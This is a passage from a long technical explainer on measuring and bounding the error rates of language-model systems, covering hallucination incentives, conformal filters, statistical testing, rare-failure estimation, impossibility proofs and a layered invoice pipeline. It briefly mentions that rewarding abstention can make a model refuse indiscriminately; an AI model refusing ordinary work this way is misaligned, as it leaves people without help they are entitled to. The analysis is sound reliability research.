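They trace such errors to two causes. The first is *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. To produce only true statements, the model would have to tell them from false ones. It can learn to tell correct grammar from incorrect grammar because the same patterns recur. But if a birthday appears only once in the training data, the model has no pattern to learn it from. A later paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows that such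 one-off facts lead to unavoidable errors even if the training text contains no mistakes.

The second cause is grading. Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for abstaining, and subtracts c points for a wrong answer. A guess that is right with probability p earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if

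p > c / (1 + c).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. That threshold rises to 95% for a penalty of 19 points and 99.9% for 999 points.

The *Nature* paper proposes "open rubrics", which show the model how its answer will be scored. A model trained this way could guess freely in a quiz but be more willing to abstain on a medical question. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding abstention in training can also make a model refuse indiscriminately, and that few benchmarks exist for teaching it when to abstain.

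In Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, Santosh Vempala, a co-author of both papers, says that hallucinations are inevitable because models learn from limited data. According to *why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's web page about the 2025 paper, they are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Both claims can be true, since no model will learn every fact, but a model could in principle detect which facts it hasn't learned.

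Better incentives wouldn't guarantee that it does. They would be most useful with a conformal method, which guarantees the error rate however poor the confidence scores are. More accurate scores would let the system meet the same target with fewer deletions and refusals.

### Groups that do worse than average

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose a tenth of all invoices are handwritten and the rest are typed. A system that is right on 95% of invoices overall and 99% of the typed ones is right on only 59% of the handwritten ones.

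Cherian and colleagues found this problem when they filtered GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. With one threshold for everyone, biographies of obscure people broke the error limit substantially more often. Rubashevskii and colleagues found similar differences between subjects. The table shows how often Gemma-3 12B's filtered answers were free of false claims when the target was 80%:

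| Subject | One threshold | Threshold adapted to the prompt | Separate threshold for each subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| Cities | 86% | 81% | 81% |
| Inventions | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| Books | 86% | 81% | 81% |
| Landmarks | 80% | 79% | 81% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% |
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 80% |

The simplest remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group. This guarantees the target within each group, but every group needs its own labelled examples. For 99.9% reliability in each of 20 groups, a developer would need at least 19,980 examples. Cherian and colleagues instead fit one rule that satisfies the guarantee for every group on a list. The rule deletes more from biographies of obscure people than from those of famous ones.

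Both approaches protect only groups defined in advance. Rubashevskii and colleagues avoid defining groups by training a small network to predict, from the prompt, how strict the threshold should be, and then calibrating the adjusted scores in the usual way. The results in the table are nearly as even as those with separate thresholds, but the mathematical guarantee still covers only the overall average. Another drawback is that the share of claims deleted from descriptions of artworks rose from 81% to 89%.

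Ye and colleagues' method, which adapts to difficulty, raised the rate for the worst-served fifth of arithmetic problems from 80% to 88%, still short of the 95% target. To address unlucky calibration sets, they also developed a variant that targets a slightly lower error rate than the developer asked for. The overall guarantee then holds for all but a small share of the calibration sets the developer might draw.

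No method can give a useful guarantee for every individual input without further assumptions. If each input is unique, the calibration set has no examples of it from which to estimate its error rate, so a method could meet the guarantee only by listing every possible answer or deleting every claim.

### What the labels count as true

A conformal guarantee is only as reliable as its labels. In the medical test, GPT-3.5-Turbo decided whether each claim agreed with a reference answer, and language models had written many of the reference answers. The 90% target therefore applied to agreement with those answers, as judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is a weaker standard than medical accuracy.

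Labelling mistakes can break the guarantee if annotators mark false claims as true, because this lowers the threshold. Marking true claims as false raises the threshold, so the filter deletes more than it needs to, but the guarantee still holds. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgements on 40 claims, and found that in most of the disagreements GPT-4o had marked as false a claim that humans judged true.

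A developer can allow for missed errors by adding them to the bound. If the labelling process overlooks a false claim in at most a share η of the filtered answers, then

share of answers with a false claim ≤ α + η.

To use this, the developer needs a reliable estimate of η from more careful annotators. At a target of 99.9%, η would have to be well below 0.1%, and a check of 40 claims can't establish that.

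Splitting an answer into claims can also introduce errors. If an answer states that a drug is safe except during pregnancy, a bad split may separate the exception from the rule, and the filter may then delete only the exception. Some systems also use a language model to turn the remaining claims back into fluent prose, and Emmenegger and colleagues warn that the model can add new claims. The guarantee covers these mistakes if annotators judge the final text a user would see and the developer splits and rewrites answers the same way in calibration as in service. If a system returns only whole answers, users never see split or rewritten text, although the scores still depend on the split.

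### Changed inputs and attackers

The ranking argument fails if new cases differ from the calibration cases. Suppose the invoice system makes errors on 2% of typed invoices and 17% of photographed ones. If a fifth of the calibration invoices are photographs, the overall error rate is 5%. If suppliers later send half of their invoices as photographs, the rate rises to 9.5%, even though the system hasn't changed.

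If the developer knows the new proportions, reweighting the calibration set can restore the guarantee. In this example, each photograph would count 2.5 times and each typed invoice 0.625 times. Cherian and colleagues' method can cover a range of such shifts, provided the developer specifies them in advance. Reweighting assumes that photographs themselves are no harder to read than before, and it can't help with a kind of document missing from the calibration set.

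To handle unfamiliar inputs, Schmaltz proposes measuring how far a new case is from the training examples in the network's internal representation. As the distance grows, the model's probabilities become more even across the labels. Beyond the largest distance in the labelled data, every label gets the same probability and the system abstains. In Schmaltz's tests, this method was more robust to changed inputs than existing calibration methods. It relies on unusual documents being far from the training examples in that representation, which an attacker can try to prevent by making a fraudulent invoice resemble a normal one.

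If attackers send at most a share ε of all requests and the rest remain exchangeable with the calibration set, the overall error rate is at most α + ε, even if every attack succeeds. That may be good enough for a chatbot that answers questions about films. For the invoice company, one forged invoice in 10,000 adds only 0.01 percentage points to the error rate, but it could cost more than all the ordinary mistakes combined.

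## How much testing an error bound takes

A developer can bound the error rate of any system by running it on a random sample of real cases and counting the mistakes. The developer doesn't need to know why the model fails, and the bound covers the whole system, including votes, filters and abstention thresholds. But demonstrating an error rate ten times lower takes ten times as many cases.

### The rule of three

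Suppose a system gets a share p of cases wrong. The chance that it handles n independent cases without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less, a system that bad would have needed unusual luck to produce a clean test. After a clean test, the developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p. The number of cases this takes is

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

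because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. The last column of the table shows how long the invoice company, with 10,000 invoices a month, would take to collect that many cases.

| Reliability | Highest error rate | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 day |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9 days |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 months |
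| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 2½ years |
| 99.9999999% | 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 25,000 years |

For 99% confidence, the figure rises to 4.6/p. A 95% claim requires about 4.7/p trials if the test turns up one mistake, and 10.5/p if it turns up five. The developer has to fix the number of trials beforehand, because stopping when the count looks good tends to make the error rate look lower than it is. If the 95% test allows no mistakes, a system whose true error rate is a tenth of the limit still has a 26% chance of failing.

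The trials have to be separate cases. Running 300 invoices 1,000 times each doesn't count as 300,000 trials, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same invoice. If the guarantee covers the answers a system delivers, abstentions don't count as trials either, so a system that answers half the time needs 600,000 invoices to show 99.999% reliability. Even a perfect run on the 165 GAIA tasks in the Princeton study would have shown only 98.2% reliability.

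### Software that lives depend on

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, because flight-control software may need a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long software with that failure rate would run in testing, on average, before its first failure. One copy would take more than 1.1 million years, and 10,000 copies tested in parallel would take 114 years.

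They also examined two possible shortcuts. The first was to extrapolate from the rate at which repairs make a program more reliable. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut was to take a majority vote among separately written programs. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs and run once a second. If their failures are independent, the vote fails with a probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Testing can't establish independence when failures are this rare. Two versions that would fail together once in 10 billion hours if they were independent might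 actually do so once in 10 million hours, and a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure.

Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a reliability target low enough to test or give up on confirming reliability by experiment, and they find neither option appealing. In *Design for Validation*, from the same NASA centre, Johnson and Butler favour proof. They call for formal mathematical methods in life-critical systems, but say these are practical only if engineers design the system to suit them.

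In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit a similar argument that they also published in 1993. They had found that evidence from testing, redundancy and good engineering practice, even combined, often fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. In such cases, they think society should decide openly whether to accept a weaker requirement, at least early in a system's life, or do without the system. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available, so they never set a fixed number, though others often credit them with one.

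Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of testing needed, but only if it is strong. Suppose an observer considers every failure rate equally plausible beforehand and then watches a system run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it runs for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has only a 50% chance of surviving another t₀ hours. Littlewood and Strigini see proofs as a different kind of evidence, which raises the probability that a program has no faults. They regret that nobody records how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

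Standards bodies have responded in different ways. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, avionics guidance offers no method for predicting software reliability from development data, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

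### Running the model is cheap and checking it is not

A language model is easier to test than an aircraft because a developer can run thousands of identical copies at once. Li and Long paid $14.28 for 38,871 calls to gpt-4.1-mini on mathematics problems. At that price, 300,000 calls would cost about $110, and three billion would cost about $1.1 million. Using a larger model or longer tasks would cost far more.

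Testing also requires knowing the right answers. A clerk who checks one invoice a minute would need 5,000 hours for 300,000 invoices and 50 million hours for three billion. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that once cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, the main doubts concerned the test equipment and the procedure that decides whether an output is correct.

A program can sometimes check outputs for errors. If it needs only information available in deployment, the developer can usually run it on every output and block the errors it finds, which is better than estimating how often they occur. Large statistical tests are most useful for errors that no such program can catch, which are also expensive to label.

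### Choosing the winner on the test set

Developers usually try several set-ups on the same examples, varying the prompt, model and number of votes, and keep the best, which invalidates the simple bound. Suppose 25 set-ups all have an error rate exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing a clean test by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. The developer would then report a bound for that set-up that is valid only for a set-up chosen in advance.

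Li and Long measured this effect with 25 set-ups of gpt-4.1-mini on school arithmetic problems. They drew 150 problems at random, picked the set-up with the fewest errors, calculated a standard 95% upper bound on its error rate, and compared that bound with its error rate on the remaining problems. In 3,000 repetitions, the bound was too low 22.5% of the time. It was too low 8% to 9% of the time when they picked from only four or five set-ups, and about 5% of the time, as intended, when the set-up was fixed in advance. The effect was smaller than in the example above, presumably because the set-ups differed in quality and tended to fail on the same problems.

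The simplest remedy is to choose a candidate using one set of examples and test it once on another. If it fails and the developer changes it, the next test needs fresh examples, because the old ones have influenced the design.

### A bound that allows for selection

Li and Long also provide a bound, which they call a certificate, that remains valid when the developer chooses and tests on the same examples. Before seeing any results, the developer lists the candidate set-ups and gives each one a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Let w be the weight of the set-up that the developer eventually chooses, e its observed error rate on n examples, and δ the permitted chance that the bound fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true error rate r satisfies

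e ln(e/r) + (1 − e) ln((1 − e)/(1 − r)) ≤ [ln(1/w) + ln(2√n × n(n + 1)/δ)] / n.

The left side is zero when the observed and true rates are equal, and grows as they move apart. The certified bound is the largest r that satisfies the inequality. Because the inequality holds for every candidate and every n at once, the developer can watch the results come in, switch candidates and stop testing at any time.

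The term ln(1/w) is the penalty for selection. With equal weights, it is 1.4 for four candidates and 3.2 for 25. If a developer instead deploys a random mixture of set-ups, the penalty becomes KL(Q‖P), a standard measure of how far the final mixture Q departs from the initial weights P. Li and Long prove that no method can avoid a penalty of roughly this size in general.

In the main example, the candidates were gpt-4.1-mini with one, three, five or nine votes. After 659 examples, five votes did best, with an error rate of 3.9%. The numerator on the right side of the formula was 21.3, which gave a certified bound of 10.9%. The error rate on the other half of the problems was also 3.9%, so the bound was valid but nearly three times that rate.

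Selection accounted for only 1.4 of the 21.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence level for another 3.0. Most of the rest came from letting the developer stop at any time. If the developer had fixed the number of examples in advance, a version of the same method would have given 6.6%. Another technique, which combines a separate running bound for each candidate, gave 6.7% and still allowed early stopping, but it works only for a fixed list of set-ups, not for random mixtures.

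The next table shows how many examples the original certificate needs to get within a factor of two of the true error rate.

| True error rate | Examples needed, 4 candidates | Examples needed, 24 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 201 | 223 |
| 10% | 571 | 626 |
| 5% | 1,387 | 1,507 |
| 2% | 4,076 | 4,388 |
| 1% | 8,917 | 9,546 |

Comparing six times as many candidates requires only 7% to 11% more examples, but halving the error rate requires more than twice as many. By Li and Long's approximate formula, a true error rate of 0.1% with four candidates would require about 110,000 examples.

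Giving more weight to the set-ups expected to do best can keep their error bounds from rising as other set-ups are added. In one test, Li and Long gave half of the total weight to a family of default set-ups and kept adding experimental ones, up to 2,787 set-ups in all. The bound for the best default stayed at 19.9%, whereas with equal weights it rose from 20.3% to 21.2%.

A developer who only wants to know which set-up is better needs far fewer labels. When two set-ups are tested on the same problems, many of the problems are hard for both, so the comparison depends only on the cases where their results differ. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 935 examples were enough to show that nine votes beat one. Bounding each error rate separately until the ranges no longer overlapped would have taken about 21,000.

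### Looking where the model fails

If most of a model's failures come from a few kinds of input, a tester can learn more by testing those inputs heavily. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to school arithmetic in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They generated about 100,000 problems from each of nine word-problem templates with slots for names and numbers. Software can calculate the answers, so nobody has to label the problems by hand. They tested three small models, usually taking a majority vote over 4 to 24 answers.

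The failures were highly concentrated. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved a single value, the fraction 2/7. In another, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct kept converting a cup of water into 16 teaspoons when the problem didn't call for it. Voting over more answers made the failures more concentrated, because voting removes only occasional mistakes.

The method, a combination of the *cross-entropy method* and *importance sampling*, has four steps:

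1. The tester draws problems at random and records which ones the model gets wrong.
2. Software raises the sampling probability of the slot values that appear in the failures. The tester repeats these two steps for ten rounds.
3. The software mixes some ordinary random sampling back in, so that no problem becomes impossible to draw.
4. The tester runs the model on N problems from the new distribution and corrects for the extra attention to hard ones.

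If P(z) is the original probability of drawing problem z and Q(z) the new one, the corrected estimate is

error rate ≈ (1/N) × the sum of P(z)/Q(z) over all failures.

Suppose a slot has 50 equally likely values, and the model fails 5% of the time on one of them and never on the others. Its overall error rate is 0.1%, so a tester would need about 100,000 random problems to see 100 failures. If the tester instead puts the bad value in half of the problems, 4,000 are enough. To correct for this oversampling, the tester counts each failure as 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and the estimate is 100 × 0.04/4,000, which is again 0.1%.

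The method needed 156 times fewer model calls than random sampling for an equally precise estimate in the best case, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with 16 votes. No other combination of model and template reduced the number of calls by more than a factor of about 17, and some saw no reduction, mostly where failures were common or spread out. On one template, the estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen, differences too small for a test of a few hundred questions to detect. For combinations with no failures in a million trials, the team reports an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate, which corresponds to more than 99.999% reliability.

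The savings may be smaller in practice. To limit costs, the team stored 16 to 40 answers to each problem and drew from them repeatedly instead of rerunning the model. This let the team calculate the true failure rate and report savings only for settings whose confidence intervals contained that rate about as often as they should. A developer who doesn't know the true rate can't make that check. If the search misses a rare group of failures, the interval may be too narrow and the estimate too low.

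Even a perfect estimate for a template would not bound the error rate in real use, because it applies to problems with one wording, in which every value is equally likely. Users ask about other situations, make typing mistakes and leave out information. The invoice company could adapt the method by testing extra photographed invoices and weighting the results by the share of its invoices that arrive as photographs. The estimate would then apply to the company's own work, but clerks would have to supply the labels.

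A related method estimates a model's accuracy on an existing question bank using fewer questions. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use earlier models' results to choose which questions to ask a new model, and need up to five times fewer for an equally narrow confidence interval. The interval doesn't cover accuracy on future requests, and its guarantee is only approximate for a finite number of questions. When they tried a standard way of making the guarantee exact, 1,200 questions gave a margin of about 157 percentage points either way, which is useless for an accuracy between 0% and 100%.

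### Estimating what a test never sees

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in an ordinary test. They sample from a copy of the model altered to misbehave more often, then weight each output by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and direct testing generally needed 10 to 20 times as many samples. Each estimate applies to one exact prompt, and harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

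In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They estimate the probability p that each prompt triggers an unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest prompts, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line through the ten highest scores and extend it to predict how risky the worst prompt in a larger set would be.

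Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and it fits a line to only ten scores.

Some methods use the model's internals. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the task as estimating how often a model's top choice is one particular token when inputs come from a known distribution. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using tiny models with one to four layers. Methods that search for inputs that produce the token often found none and returned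 an estimate of zero. A method that recombines the model's internal activations avoided this but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, though it depends on how well a fitted distribution matches the real activations.

They suggest choosing a method based on whether an estimate that is too high or one that is too low would be worse, since a high estimate may be safer in an audit for catastrophic failures. A developer can use these techniques to decide where to look and to find signs that a test with no failures missed something. But none of them provides a proven upper limit on how often a system will fail in service, whereas a large enough test on real cases does if it finds no failures.

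### What can invalidate a bound

Wrong labels can make a bound too high or too low. If 1% of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect model will seem to fail 1% of the time, so the test can never show that a model is 99.9% accurate. In *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up examples from ten benchmarks and found that leading models of the time still made real mistakes on simple questions, though developers often dismiss the last few errors on an old benchmark as faulty labels.

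As with conformal filters, labels that miss errors are more dangerous. If clerks overlook a fifth of misread totals at random, a test that finds no errors in 300,000 invoices bounds the true rate at 1.25 in 100,000 instead of 1. But if they never notice a particular kind of mistake, such as a payment to the wrong one of two similarly named suppliers, the test puts no limit on how often that mistake occurs.

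The test cases also have to resemble the cases the system will meet, so changed inputs and attackers undermine this bound as they do a conformal one. A separate bound for each type of invoice would help when the mix of types changes, but each type would then need its own 3/p error-free trials.

Like any guarantee, the bound applies only to the exact configuration tested, which for Li and Long includes the software that extracts the answer and the rule for breaking ties. If the company fixes a mistake that the test uncovered, it has a new system, and the earlier clean trials no longer count towards the 3/p it needs. A model update has the same effect, so the company should use a fixed model version where the provider offers one.

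At 99.999%, collecting the invoices for one test takes two and a half years, by which time the provider may well have withdrawn the version under test. The company could test a new version on the stored, labelled invoices, which saves the clerks' time. But if it has used the earlier results to improve the prompt, it is again making choices based on the test set. Repeated tests also increase the chance of getting a false bound by luck. To keep the total risk of a false bound at 5% over 20 updates, the company could limit the risk to 0.25% per test, which requires about 6/p clean trials instead of 3/p.

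## Building a high-reliability mode from several layers

Each method covered so far deals with some kinds of error and leaves others. A high-reliability mode would combine them: software rules out the errors it can, filters and tests limit the rest, and a person handles the cases that the system can't verify. The theorems in several papers that every language model must hallucinate don't rule this out, because they apply to a system that has to answer every possible question, which an invoice system does not.

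### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use an argument that Georg Cantor invented to compare the sizes of infinite sets. Suppose someone lists all the models in some broad class, along with all possible questions. The correct answers are then defined by going down the diagonal of the table and reversing each answer there:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
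|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Correct answer | No | Yes | No |

Model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on. More training doesn't help, because the list includes every stage of a model's training as a separate model. If an answer can be any string of text, some string differs from all the answers the first n models give to question n, and the proof can define that string as the correct answer. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many questions.

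The proof shows that for some set of correct answers, every model on the list makes mistakes, but not that this happens for every set. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the argument and acknowledges that it needs a set of correct answers defined from outside the list of models. The correct answers in the proof depend on the models' replies. The sum of an invoice's line items doesn't depend on them, and an ordinary adding program always gets it right.

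*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which every model fails on infinitely many questions under one fixed set of acceptable answers. No program could answer all the questions acceptably, since it would itself count as a model. But infinitely many failures can be rare in practice, as the paper's title suggests. For example, a model could fail on infinitely many questions, all longer than a million words, and its users might never notice.

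Abstention also falls outside the theorem. Xu and colleagues assume exactly one correct output for every possible string of text, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be that output. If a system can decline to answer and has a sound checker for some class of error, it can turn every wrong answer of that kind into a refusal. The impossibility result then limits how often the system answers instead of how reliable its answers are.

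### Whether failures run out in a narrow domain

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Architecture of Errors* that developers may keep discovering new kinds of failure in language models in general, but not in any one well-defined use, which they call a *patch*. A patch fixes the inputs, data formats, users, reference documents, standard for accepting an answer, policies, workflow length and time period. If the invoice company starts accepting invoices from another country, it has a new patch.

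Their negative result is that no finite set of fixes can cover every failure if new failures keep appearing that no fix for earlier ones covers. This follows almost directly from the assumption. The result also concerns the worst case, so the uncovered failures could be extremely rare.

The claim that failures within a patch are few and repetitive rests mainly on three collections of errors. ErrorAtlas sorts the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories, and most of the failures fall into the largest categories. MWPES-300K collects 304,865 mistakes on math word problems, and a few categories dominate for each model. On the HumanEval programming problems, two types of error message account for 86% of failures across 14 models.

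The programming figure is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the two messages is Python's `AssertionError`, which appears when a program runs but gives the wrong result on a test. Thousands of unrelated mistakes can produce it, so a short list of messages doesn't imply a short list of causes or fixes. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that researchers choose the categories and that nobody has measured how well they match the underlying failures. They also report that showing a model the results of running its code helps with syntax errors but not with faulty logic.

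None of the three collections comes from a single company's system observed over time. The natural test would be to log a deployed system's failures and see whether new kinds stop appearing, but Arbuzov and colleagues know of no published curve that tracks this. The idea that failures cluster is also untested on agents. The arithmetic failures that Kim and colleagues traced to a few values support it, but arithmetic is a much narrower domain than most businesses have.

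Even if the claim is right, a short list of fixes may not be enough for high reliability. Arbuzov and colleagues approximate the share of errors that disappears when a developer fixes the m most common of C kinds of failure as

ln m / ln C.

To reduce the error rate from e to ε, the developer therefore needs at least C^(1 − ε/e) fixes, rounded up:

| Reduction in errors | Fixes needed, 17 kinds of failure | Fixes needed, 50 kinds of failure |
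|---|---|---|
| By half | 5 | 8 |
| To a tenth | 13 | 34 |
| To a hundredth | 17 | 49 |

Adding two nines of reliability, which means cutting the failure rate by a factor of 100, requires handling almost every kind of failure on the list, including the rare ones that are hardest to find. If the number of known kinds grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed, as Arbuzov and colleagues assume, finding five more kinds requires observing about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more requires about 220 times as many.

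Excluding a whole class of errors is therefore better, where possible, than fixing them one at a time. Arbuzov and colleagues collected 28 results on targeted fixes, seven of which eliminate a class of error by design, using constrained decoders, proof checkers or syntax checks. In others, the model hands work to a program. In one of these, a model wrote code to do its arithmetic instead of doing it in words, which raised its score on a set of problems with large numbers from 20.1% to 61.5%. Most of its remaining mistakes were in understanding the problem.

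### The invoice system, assembled

Using the methods from the earlier sections, the company could process each invoice like this:

1. Ordinary code checks that the invoice is typed, in English and from an existing supplier.
2. The model reads the invoice, reasons freely, and then fills in a record under a grammar that allows "unreadable" in any field. It also writes a reason for the auditors, and can cite only sections that exist in the policy.
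3. A program adds up the line items and tax and compares the result with the recorded total.
4. A rule checker compares the record with the purchase order and the formalised spending policy.
5. A statistical filter scores the recorded values and the written reason, and stops the invoice if any score is below a calibrated threshold.
6. The payment function looks up the supplier's account in the approved list, checks the ledger for an earlier payment, and pays.

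An invoice that fails any step goes to a clerk, with the name of the failed step. The filter stops the whole invoice instead of deleting only the doubtful claims, because an invoice without an amount can't be paid.

Some layers catch errors they weren't built for. If the model misreads a total of 1,580 as 1,850, the grammar accepts the number, but the line items add up to 1,580, so the invoice goes to a clerk. The mistake gets past this check only if the model also misreads a line item by the same amount, or if the invoice has a single line and the model copies the wrong figure twice.

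The format layer alone guarantees very little. Microsoft engineers built a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into structured summaries. *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that every output was valid JSON but none met the project's data contract, which required particular sections for the next crew and for compliance checks. The engineers found that the model was doing work that belonged in ordinary software, so they divided the fields between the two and rebuilt the process in four passes. Microsoft reports that all the outputs then met the required schema, which shows that the summaries had the right structure but not that their contents were true.

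A tool for reading legislation uses a similar design. Its documentation, *LLM Reliability and Guardrails*, describes a pipeline that uses Claude in only one step, to extract provisions, account names and dollar amounts from bills. Deterministic code then verifies the results. Because only the extraction step uses a model, the developer knows where to look for invented text.

### Adding up the error limits

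The company now has a separate limit for most of the error classes in its system:

| Error class | What limits it | Share of invoices affected |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed record | Grammar and parser | None |
| Wrong arithmetic | Program | None |
| Invented clause | List of policy sections | None |
| Forbidden payment | Payment function | None |
| Policy breach | Rule checker | At most 0.5% |
| Misread field or unsupported reason | Statistical filter | At most 1% |
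| Payment for nothing | Nothing | No limit |

"None" assumes the code, the supplier list and the ledger are correct. The two percentages are illustrative, and the 0.5% allows for mistakes in turning the policy into formal rules.

To get an overall limit, the company can simply add these figures. If at most 100 invoices in 10,000 contain unsupported text and at most 50 break the policy, then at most 150 have either fault, and fewer if some have both. In general,

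chance of at least one error ≤ sum of the chances of each error.

This is called the *union bound*. It holds however strongly the errors are correlated, which matters because difficult invoices tend to cause several problems at once. The total here is 1.5%. Assuming that the errors were independent would lower it only to 1.495%.

The same addition works for confidence. Suppose the company has 97.5% confidence in each of the two limits. Each then has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5%, and the company can have 95% confidence in both. Both limits can come from the same test. If auditors check 736 randomly chosen invoices for both kinds of error and find none, that supports the 0.5% limit, which needs all 736 invoices, and the 1% limit, which needs only 368.

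A single test of the whole system would require less testing. If the company tested 199 invoices and found no errors of either kind, it could claim the same 1.5% limit with 95% confidence. Separate limits are more useful when different people check different errors, or when the company expects to change one layer and wants to keep the evidence for the others.

The error limits all have to be percentages of the same total. If the system pays 7,500 of every 10,000 invoices and sends 2,500 to clerks, then 150 faulty invoices are 1.5% of all invoices but 2% of automatic payments. The company also has to decide whether its promise covers the clerks' mistakes.

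When several checks target the same kind of error, their miss rates can be multiplied only if the checks fail independently. Suppose the filter misses 5% of wrong reasons and a second model misses 10%. If their failures are independent, 0.5% of wrong reasons get past both. Without assuming independence, the company can guarantee only that no more than 5% do, which is the smaller of the two rates. The second check therefore adds nothing to the guarantee until the company has tested the pair together.

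*When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026) illustrates how far off multiplying failure rates can be. Eight AI services tried to repair corrupted records, and each failed about 59% of the time on average. If their failures had been independent, all eight would have failed on at most about 1.7% of the records. They all failed on 4.6% when each service got its own random corruption of the record, and on 7.0% when all eight got the same one. The exact figures are tentative because the study used synthetic data and did not meet its preset criteria for confirming its hypothesis. In the invoice system, every layer works from the same scan, which is closer to the 7.0% case.

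### Errors outside the total

The union bound covers only the errors on the list. A forged invoice from an approved supplier, with a matching purchase order and correct arithmetic, would pass all six steps, and so would a genuine invoice for goods that never arrived. If a fraudster persuades an employee to change a supplier's bank details in the approved list, the payment function will send money to the new account.

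These errors come from false or missing facts, so rearranging the existing layers would not reveal them. The company could require the warehouse to confirm each delivery, and have someone phone the supplier on a known number before changing any bank details. Each check adds information from outside the invoice and turns an unbounded error into one the company can define and count. A delivery confirmation can still be wrong, for example if someone in the warehouse signs for an empty box.

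An honest promise would therefore list the classes in the table and explicitly exclude fraud by suppliers or staff. The phrase "98.5% reliable" would suggest that the other errors were covered too.

### Checks that withhold and checks that repair

Adding layers can make a system's delivered answers more reliable without making the model better at its task. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, published in November 2026, describes a benchmark of six such layers. Voting and self-correction did not recover accuracy and only withheld doubtful records. Deterministic checks did better than paid models. The first step, in which a model extracts the data, limited how many usable records the pipeline could deliver.

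A filter that can only pass or withhold records cannot raise the yield of correct ones. If the model extracts 90% of records correctly, a perfect filter would deliver exactly those, and a real one delivers fewer because it also withholds some good records. Adding another filter can only lower the yield further. To deliver more than 90% of records correctly, the system has to improve the extraction itself.

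Voting and self-correction are meant to repair errors, and sometimes they do. But a vote repairs an error only if the correct answer is the most common one, and a model that reviews its own record without new information is likely to repeat its misreading. Disagreement between answers is still a useful reason to abstain. InfoQ therefore advises developers to replace generation with lookups where they can, measure yield as well as accuracy, and fix extraction before adding more checks.

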